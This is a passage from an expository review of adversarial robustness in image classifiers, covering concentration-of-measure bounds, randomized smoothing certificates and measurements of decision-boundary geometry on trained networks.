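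*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) avoids assumptions about photographs by counting every possible grid of pixels equally. Its theorem applies to any class that contains no more than half of all grids. For grids of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, it implies that changing about 630 of the 150,528 values is enough to move more than 99% of the class's grids into a different class. Dai and Gifford point out that this also applies to a person sorting pictures on a screen. But nearly all possible grids look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share of them that every photograph could be an exception, just as a clean image can be an exception among its noisy copies.

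### Measuring concentration on real images

Whether these theorems explain adversarial examples in practice depends on how real images are distributed. Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence against concentration in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore make slightly more mistakes than this network, yet have those mistakes lie much further from most digits. Such a half-space exists because the digits vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions.

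Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to measure how concentrated the images are. They searched for a set that contains at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If the images were concentrated, every set containing that share would have nearly all images within ε of it. Nobody can search all possible sets, so they searched only unions of balls for the l2 norm and, for the l-infinity norm, sets made up of everything outside a union of boxes. They proved that the result approaches the true concentration as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates.

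In the l-infinity search, they selected the training images in the densest regions, measuring density by the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour. They grouped these images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then counted how many separate test images fell in the error set and how many were within ε of it.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one error set contained 5.94% of the test images, and 18.13% lay in it or within ε of it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues failed on 52.96% of images under attacks of that size. The comparison is uneven because this network mislabelled 12.7% of images even without an attack. With a larger error set containing 14.22% of the images, the share in it or within ε of it rose to 29.21%, still far below 52.96%. In the l2 norm with ε = 0.49, the share grew only from 5.14%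 to 5.83%. The network came close to the estimated limit only on MNIST, where it failed on 10.70% of images and the limit was 8.28%.

The 2019 paper concludes that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. The search supports this conclusion because one error set with few images nearby is enough to show that concentration does not make a high failure rate unavoidable, and a better search can only lower the estimate. The search does not show that any training method could produce a classifier with those errors. It places the error set where images are sparse, and there is no reason to expect a network to make all its mistakes there.

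*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) lowered the estimates by using a better search. It first extended the Gaussian inequality to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For l2 distances, the half-space that gains the least then faces the direction in which the noise varies most, so the new method searches for half-spaces in real data by starting from the directions in which the images vary most. On artificial Gaussian data, where the exact answer was 84.13%, this method gave 84.18%, while the older method found no useful set.

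On CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues found a half-space that contains 5.22% of the test images. Only 6.28% are inside it or within 8/255 of it, compared with 18.13% for the older method. On MNIST, the corresponding share fell from 7.24% to 1.75%, so the apparent match with the network of Mądry and colleagues disappeared. They conclude that concentration is not an important factor in the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. Their result does not weaken the bound for noisy copies, because researchers add that noise themselves and know that it is Gaussian.

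Concentration also doesn't depend on what the images show. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two classes that form two Gaussian clouds. The error set with the fewest points nearby is a half-space at the far end of one cloud. A reasonable classifier would rarely err there, since all the surrounding points belong to the same class. It would more likely err between the clouds, where many points are nearby.

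To make the estimate more realistic, Zhang and Evans used labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored an image's uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% call an image a cat, its official label, and 20% call it a dog, the score is 0.5. Images that leading networks misclassified had much higher scores than randomly chosen images. When they considered only error sets with similarly high scores, the best achievable robustness was much lower than in the earlier estimates. Ambiguous images may therefore explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. But the new limit applies only to classifiers whose mistakes fall on ambiguous images, rather than to every classifier.

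Most of these measurements used small images, although the theorems are about what happens as the dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore compared the same pictures at several resolutions. They used photographs of seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box containing all its images. If the volume is written as exp(−λn), the average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes thus occupy a rapidly shrinking part of the space as the resolution rises, whereas the theorems require their probability to be spread out. The exact volumes are uncertain because the estimates took at least 30,000 images per class, most of which the researchers made by rotating, cropping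 or otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals.

They inserted these values into a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which predicts adversarial examples even for perfect classifiers if no class is packed too densely. At λ = 2.91, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only once the mean squared change per pixel value reaches about 0.93, on a scale where changing every value from black to white gives 1. Real attacks typically succeeded with a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

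Yet the attacks did become easier at higher resolution when measured per pixel. For one adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell about thirtyfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The l2 length of the change rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, while the number of pixel values rose 39-fold, so each value changed less on average. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this trend comes from how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real images or from the design of neural networks.

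## Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee against adversarial perturbations

A network can label nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly and still misclassify an image very close to the clean one. Randomized smoothing addresses this by building a new classifier that runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. A low error rate under noise guarantees that this vote stays correct within some distance of the clean image, whatever the shape of the network's error set.

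### The vote and its safe radius

The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the class that the original network f is most likely to return for x plus Gaussian noise of level σ. Other researchers had already proved that g's prediction withstands small changes to x, but the distances they guaranteed were shorter than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest distance that can be guaranteed knowing only how likely f is to return each class under this noise.

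Take two classes, A and B, and suppose f returns A for a share p_A of the noisy copies, where p_A is above one half. Then g returns A for every image within an l2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length t. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, and the vote switches only if f returns A for less than half of them. The defender knows only the share of noisy copies around x for which f returns A. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst f consistent with that share, the one that returns A least often around x + δ.

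Such an f should return B at the points whose probability grows most when the noise moves from x to x + δ. This growth depends only on how far a point lies along δ, so the worst region for B is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, rests on the same reasoning. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the attack moves the centre of the noise t closer to it. The share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which stays above one half as long as t is less than R.

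No formula can guarantee a larger R without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, there is a linear classifier with the same p_A whose vote under noise switches. If f is linear, g gives the same answers as f, and R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

With more than two classes, let p_B be the share of the runner-up. The radius becomes

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

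In the worst case, a change of length t lowers the share of A as before and raises the share of B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + t/σ). The two shares are equal at t = R. Researchers often simplify the calculation by assuming that all votes not cast for A go to a single rival, which gives the two-class formula again. The resulting radius is valid but sometimes smaller than necessary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simpler formula gives no guarantee when p_A is one half or less. If A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.58σ.

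### A lower bound for the vote, an upper bound for the network

When A is the correct class, p_A is 1 − μ, where μ is the noise error rate of f. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ), the two-class radius is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as in the flat-boundary model and the isoperimetric bound. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the radius is again 0.23.

The 0.23 bounds a different distance in each result. By the isoperimetric bound, a typical noisy copy is at most 0.23 from an error of f, while by the smoothing theorem, the clean image is at least 0.23 from an error of g. The extreme case for both is a half-space, where f and g are the same classifier, so the results agree there.

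For other error sets, g can be far more robust than f. With the needle of errors that starts 0.01 from a CIFAR-10 image, a change of about 0.01 can fool f, but no change shorter than about 8.5 can fool g.

Smoothing can also make a classifier worse. If f errs everywhere outside a sphere of radius 5.71 centered on the clean image, its label survives any smaller change. The vote, however, switches after a change of only about 1.37, because the noise then carries most copies out of the sphere. The certificate of 0.23 still holds, but it is far below 1.37. With a radius of 5.3, g mislabels even the clean image, which f labels correctly.

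The theorem thus supports one version of the claim that reducing noise failures reduces adversarial ones. Lowering the error rate of f under noise provably makes the vote more robust to adversarial perturbations, but the nearest error of f may stay where it is.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that class, and uses the count to calculate a lower limit on p_A that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. If the limit exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. When 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed class, the lower limit is 98.90% and the radius is 2.29σ, slightly less than the 2.33σ it would be if p_A were known to be 99%.

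Suppose instead that all 100,000 answers are correct. The true share could still be slightly below 1, so the lower limit is the share at which all 100,000 would be correct once in a thousand attempts. That share is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.99993) × σ, or about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at 99.9% confidence, even for a classifier that returns A everywhere. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

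Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 such pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Classifying a picture without certifying it is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker could also force abstentions by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied.

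In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that methods that certify robustness by adding noise are inefficient. They argue that in high dimensions, even an image very close to the boundary needs exponentially many noisy copies before one is likely to be misclassified. With 3,072 dimensions and a flat boundary, noise twice as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it less than once in 10¹⁹⁰ attempts.

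Smoothing can still certify an input when errors of f are too rare for sampling to find, and the vote is safer when they are that rare. A certificate needs only an upper bound on how common errors are, which a long run of correct answers provides. The number of samples needed depends on how many multiples of σ the defender wants to certify and is the same for 3,072 dimensions as for 150,528.

The exponential decline also assumes that the noise stays the same length as the dimension grows. The length of Gaussian noise at a fixed σ grows in proportion to √n, so the error rate in the flat-boundary model is the same in any number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues themselves note that Gaussian samples behave like samples from a ball whose radius grows this way. Their objection does hold against using noise to look for weaknesses in f itself, since f can classify 100,000 noisy samples correctly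 and still make an error at a distance of 0.01.

### How much accuracy survives certification

The usual score is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a safe radius of at least r. A high score requires a network that is very accurate in noise. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, for example, f must label at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. Networks trained only on clean images fall far short of this, so Cohen and colleagues trained with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ as the vote. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. A change of length 1 can alter a hundred pixel values by about 25 steps each out of 255, or a thousand by about 8.

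*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) kept an ordinary classifier and added a second network, a denoiser, to clean up each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined. But the custom-trained denoisers were too weak to compete, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5.

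In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. They matched the model's noise setting to σ, ran it once on each noisy copy and passed the result to a standard classifier, without retraining either network. This certified 71.1% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5, up from 57% for the best earlier method.

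Running the diffusion model once worked better than the usual many small steps. The usual procedure adds fresh noise at each step and then fills in sharp details that may belong to another class, whereas a single pass leaves a blurry but mostly faithful picture. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 60.1% of denoised pictures correctly when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

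Even a single pass through the denoiser sometimes returns a picture unlike the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for noise that made the denoised picture hardest to classify, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples, and trained the classifier to label those pictures correctly. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with σ chosen separately for each radius.

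| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for Carlini and colleagues, so its standard error is four to five percentage points. The lead at radius 0.5 could therefore be chance, but the lead at radius 3 is too large for that. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues still have the better figure at radius 0.5 (65.5% against 62.8%), while Hedayatnia and colleagues have the better figure at radius 1 (46.6% against 35.5%).

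No single σ is best at every radius. With σ = 0.25 and the 10,000 samples per picture that Carlini and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.8, so certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero. With σ = 1 they could certify radius 3 for some pictures, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 60.0%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the average certified radius rises with σ and then falls, because heavy noise carries most noisy copies out of any class region that is bounded or narrow.

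*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets σ separately for each picture. An attacker could then try to change the choice of σ instead of the label, so the method also chooses σ by a smoothed vote and certifies only the smaller of the radii for σ and the label. On CIFAR-10 it certified 45% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 3% at radius 2.5, compared with 57% and 0% for a fixed σ of 0.25, and 32% and 2% for a fixed σ of 1. Certification took about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

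Researchers have also summarized a classifier by its average certified radius, which can mislead because the radius grows without limit as p_A, the accuracy in noise, approaches 1. Raising p_A from 99.9% to 99.99% on an easy picture adds 0.63σ to the radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% on a hard one adds 0.25σ. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily high average radius. They recommend reporting how p_A varies across pictures.

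Much of the work in 2026 has tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast with higher certified accuracy. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. Their test runs the network once on each picture, then approves or rejects it. They calibrate the test so that, on average, at most 5% of future pictures are approved even though an attack has switched their label. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing, which ran the network 2,000 times per picture. The 5% limit is an average over pictures, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular one.

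Other certificates need no sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes. Dividing the winning class's lead by that rate gives a radius within which the prediction is certain not to change. Earlier networks of this type had at most about 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* scales them to between one and two billion and improves on their certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8%.

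### Why the guarantee is weak in the l-infinity norm

If each of n pixel values changes by at most ε, the l2 length of the whole change can reach ε√n, so an l2 radius R covers every l-infinity change up to R/√n. On ImageNet, an l2 radius of 0.5 covers l-infinity changes up to 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit picture. Covering the common attack limit of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, guaranteeing those radii requires noise with σ of at least 0.46 and 3.2 respectively, for pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

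*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the factor √n remains for any noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. As in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, the noise mostly cancels in the sum while an attacker's changes add up, so an ε of order σ/√n is enough to switch the vote. Within a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, no distribution beats Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor when the vote is nearly unanimous.

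*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to noise of any distribution, including noise correlated across pixels. For a fixed l-infinity radius, the noise variance must grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of the pixel values. This is because the noise around a picture must overlap heavily with the noise around its altered version, or some classifier could tell them apart and change its vote. The noise must therefore be wide in every direction an attacker can use, and l-infinity attacks can reach a length of order ε√n in at least n/2 perpendicular directions.

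Both results concern guarantees that must hold for every possible f, so a method that uses more information about the network could do better. The growth in noise may also matter less than it seems, because Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise. If the tolerable σ grew in proportion to √n in this way, the l-infinity radius would not shrink as pictures got larger. But the ImageNet classifier of Carlini and colleagues already mislabels or abstains on 40% of pictures at σ = 1, less than a third of the noise that a radius of 8/255 would require.

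## Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on five trained networks. Three classify CIFAR-10 images: one with ordinary training, one with Gaussian augmentation up to σ = 0.4, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released. The other two are Inception v3 ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with the same augmentation.

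### Noise level against distance

For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. They then ran PGD from the clean image and recorded the distance to the nearest error it found. At this error rate the formula predicts a distance of 2.33σ.

Some correlation between the two quantities is almost inevitable, since an image close to the boundary tends to be easy to misclassify with either noise or an attack. The slope is a stricter test because the formula predicts its value in advance, and other error sets give other slopes. Errors behind nine equally distant planes at right angles would give a slope of about 3.1 instead of 2.33. A thousand such planes would give 4.3, and errors everywhere outside a sphere around a CIFAR-10 image would give 57. A network whose errors extended towards the images in thin spikes would fall far below the line.

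Most of the plotted points lie close to the line for a flat boundary. Noise caused errors on many images, not just a few difficult ones. Even for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

However, each plotted point summarizes 50 images by their median noise level and median distance, with bars that cover the middle half of the images. If one image in ten had an error ten times closer than the formula predicts, the medians and bars could look the same. The plot therefore supports the formula for typical images but provides little evidence about exceptions.

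The measured distances are also capped at 1, because the PGD search went no further. An image whose nearest error is 3 away is therefore recorded as 1. The predicted line reaches a distance of 1 at σ = 0.43, so the experiment cannot test the formula on images that withstand stronger noise than that.

The adversarially trained network departs from the line the most. Its errors are further from the image than the flat-boundary model predicts from its performance in noise. Several boundaries at similar distances, or one boundary that bends around the image, would have this effect. PGD may also have missed nearer errors.

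That last possibility affects every point on the plot, since PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. The measurements establish that errors exist about as close as the formula predicts, but they are weaker evidence that no error is much closer. A much closer error would count against the flat-boundary model, and if PGD missed it, the model would seem to fit better than it does.

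Even a perfect fit to the formula would not explain why the boundary is where it is. A linear classifier satisfies the formula exactly, whether its boundary is close to the images because it had too few training examples or because it relies on fragile features. A good fit is therefore evidence that adversarial examples and random-noise failures involve the same boundary, but not that they share a cause.

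### Noisy copies against the isoperimetric bound

In the second experiment, Ford and colleagues started the attack from noisy images instead of clean ones. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps on every copy, and took the median distance to an error. They compared this median with the isoperimetric bound, once with the noise fixed at σ = 0.1 and once with the noise level chosen for each image to give a 1% error rate. In all five networks, the median distance was already close to the bound. They attribute most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's advantage in this experiment to its lower error rate in noise.

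This comparison can detect scattered errors that the first experiment might miss. For example, a thousand planes at right angles would put the median noisy copy at about half the distance the bound allows, so a network near the bound cannot have errors spread around the image like that. Two opposite planes are harder to rule out because they would give a distance within about 20% of the bound.

PGD can miss the nearest errors to the noisy copies, so the measured median may be higher than the true one. A measured median above the bound would prove that this had happened, because no classifier can exceed the bound. A result just below the bound is less conclusive. The true median could be much lower if 200 steps of PGD did not find the nearest errors, and the network would then be less robust than a half-space with the same error rate.

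### Two-dimensional slices

Ford and colleagues also plotted the boundary on two-dimensional slices of image space, colouring each point by the class the network assigns to it. Each of their two main slices is the plane through a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from a targeted PGD attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class. In both slices, the two errors lie in one connected region whose edge looks nearly straight.

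The numbers printed with the CIFAR-10 slice are inconsistent. According to the caption, the network labels 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at σ = 0.04, and the half-space model predicts an error at a distance of 0.081. But the model's formula gives a distance of 0.115 for an error rate of 0.21%, and a distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of about 2.1%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.159, which is 1.4 times the distance predicted from 0.21% and almost twice the distance predicted from 2.1%.

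The ImageNet slice starts from a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labels 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. The targeted attack found one at 0.189, somewhat closer than predicted. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reached the class "indri" (a lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

This does not refute the formula, because the 0.1% includes only copies labelled "poodle". If the boundary with "indri" were flat and 0.024 away, noise at σ = 0.08 would carry about 38% of the copies across it. Either noise already changes the panda's label often or that boundary is far from flat, but the caption does not give the share of copies labelled "indri", so the published numbers are not enough to tell which. A prediction for one class can be misleading when another class is closer, and the main experiment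 avoids this problem by counting errors of every class.

The appendix shows more slices, all around one CIFAR-10 test image. At σ = 0.05 the network mislabels about 1.7% of this image's noisy copies, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network mislabels. The average lies 0.33 from the clean image, compared with 2.77 for a typical noisy copy, because the sideways movements largely cancel. The network mislabels the average too, with 55.3% confidence. This is consistent with errors filling a half-space, since the average of points beyond a plane is also beyond it. If the errors lay on opposite sides of the image, their average would be close to the clean image, which the network labels correctly with 99.9995% confidence.

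Some of the appendix slices look quite different. In one that goes through the clean image and two errors from random noise, both errors lie very close to the boundary, but the boundary does not appear to come near the clean image. A flat boundary would produce the same picture, so this slice is not a counterexample. Each noisy error has moved mostly parallel to the boundary, so the plane through the three points is nearly parallel to it too. With a flat boundary 0.106 from the image, the nearest error within such a slice would be about 1.7 away.

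The appendix also contains a slice in a completely random plane. By the same geometry, a flat boundary at 0.106 would stay outside the circle of typical noisy copies in about nine out of ten random slices. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary does appear far from the image in most random cross-sections. It also shows that the boundary around a single image can look highly curved, flat or distant, depending on the directions chosen for the cross-section.

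A slice is a more serious exception when it contains a PGD error and a noise error of different classes. The nearest error and the typical noise error then lie behind different boundaries, so a single half-space cannot describe both. In the slices made with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, one noisy image also falls into neither the correct class nor the class of the PGD error.

A slice can prove that two errors are connected, because a path within the plane is also a path in the full space. But proving that the boundary is flat in the other 3,070 directions requires measurements in many directions at once.

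### Distances in random directions

Fawzi and colleagues made such measurements in their 2016 paper. For the semi-random attacker, who can use only m randomly chosen directions, they measured the factor by which the smallest successful change grew and divided it by the predicted factor, √(n/m). A value of 1 therefore means that the measurement matches the prediction. The table gives the average and standard deviation over 1,000 images, with new random directions for each image.

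| Network and data | m/n = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

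Every average lies between 1.00 and 1.10. The large spread for MNIST is consistent with a flat boundary, because 1/100 of its 784 pixel values leaves only about eight directions, and some random sets of eight help the attacker much more than others. With a perfectly flat boundary, this random variation alone would produce a spread of about 0.34 for MNIST, 0.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. The ImageNet networks vary three to four times as much as this, so their boundaries deviate from flatness around individual images, but only by several percent (or the attack works better on some images than on others).

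These ratios are less sensitive to a weak attack than Ford and colleagues' distances. Fawzi and colleagues used a search to estimate both the restricted and the unrestricted distance. If the search overshoots both by 20%, the ratio stays the same. But the attacker still has some choice of direction at 1/100, so the table does not test the formula for pure noise.

Franceschi and colleagues predicted how much noise they could add to 200 ImageNet pictures before VGG-19 mislabelled 1.5% of the noisy copies. The predictions used a single constant, which they had fitted on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They were accurate for every type of noise tested, from sparse noise, which puts most of the change in a few pixels, to dense noise. The researchers also predicted how coarsely they could round the pixel values of 8,000 pictures without changing the label. Roughly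 as predicted, most pictures kept their label with only 3 bits per value, which is eight levels instead of 256.

Franceschi and colleagues' predictions worked less well when the noise depended on the picture. In one test on 30,000 images, they added noise only to nearly white pixels. On pictures with many such pixels, VGG-19 sometimes tolerated more noise than the theory allowed. The prediction assumes that the direction of the decision boundary is unrelated to where the noise falls. They suggest that this assumption fails here because white pixels often belong to the background.

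### Newer networks and finer measurements

Later work has examined parts of the argument on more recent networks. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far one can move from an image before a network stops behaving linearly. They studied encoders, which are the parts of networks that turn an image into a list of features, including convolutional networks and transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. For each image, they compared the actual change in the features with the change predicted by the network's derivatives. Along random directions, the median distance at which the two differed by more than 10% was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is an average change of 1/255 per pixel value.

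Noise at σ = 0.1 amounts to 25.5 grey levels, between 80 and 500 times the change at which the features stop following the linear prediction. The prediction therefore fails well before noise is large enough to cause errors, and adversarial training hardly changed this. So a good fit to the flat-boundary line is not evidence that the network itself is linear.

Attacks operate much closer to the image, but the linear prediction is still only approximate there. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the classifier with its linear approximation and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. In a linear network, the first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, that step changed the label for 8.5% to 39.4% of images, although the gap between the class scores typically changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The first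 step had a median l2 length of 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the classifier.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, predict the error rate in noise from linear approximations, using one flat boundary for each wrong class. A noisy copy of an image may lie beyond several of these boundaries, so adding up the probabilities of crossing each one would count it several times. Their formula corrects for this by taking the angles between the boundaries into account. The angles matter in practice, since they found that the boundaries of trained networks are far from perpendicular to one another.

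Han and colleagues' simplest estimator uses the slope of the scores at the clean image, but they note that this approximation holds only for small noise. They therefore also use a linear approximation designed to hold over the whole range of the noise, and report that their estimators are accurate on standard deep networks. This independently supports a flat-boundary account of noise errors, provided the account includes several boundaries. Because the estimators predict the error rate without running an attack, these results don't establish where the nearest adversarial example lies.

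Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's shape directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using ResNet-family networks and 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they searched for the closest error, then for the closest error in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sharp protrusions. The result covers only 50 of 3,072 dimensions, and they discarded samples that needed impossible pixel values, which made up as much as 60% of the samples for the ordinary network.

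Their curvature measurements help explain why a flat model of the boundary can work for noise even though the boundary is curved. The boundary curves much more in the directions an attack selects than in random directions, and noise moves an image mostly in random directions. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, so part of the effect on noise cancels. In ordinary networks, the average bend near an adversarial example tends to be away from the image. This would make errors in noise rarer than they would be with a flat boundary at the same distance, so the nearest error would be closer than the noise error rate suggests.

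Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, yet in the 2019 plot by Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network fits the flat-boundary line worst. That line assumes a single plane, and Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training usually increases the number of different wrong classes close to an image. Several flat boundaries at similar distances would explain the departure from the line, but nobody has tested this on the network in that plot.

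Transformers and convolutional networks may differ in their distance to the decision boundary. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) moved ImageNet pictures along the direction of the fast gradient sign method until the label changed, and transformers generally needed a longer step. Because the step measures distance in one direction, it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. The experiment also did not compare this distance with an error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues made that comparison only for convolutional networks.

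## Networks that withstand random noise but not adversarial perturbations

In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that the distance from an image to the nearest error is about what the image's error rate in noise predicts. Sutton and colleagues studied similar networks and got nearly the opposite impression. They found images that an attacker could push into the wrong class with a faint change, but that kept their label under each of thousands of random changes several times as large. They call this the "paradox of apparent stability" and conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect or remove adversarial weaknesses. Their theory uses the same flat boundary as Ford and colleagues' theory, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

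### A bound that shrinks with the number of pixels

Suppose an image lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary, and a random change takes it to a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around it. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the change almost always has a length close to δ. The chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

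The boundary slices a cap off the ball, and the cap's flat face is a disc of radius √(δ² − ε²). The whole cap fits inside half of a ball with the same radius and centre as the disc. Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so the cap takes up at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2) of the original ball's volume.

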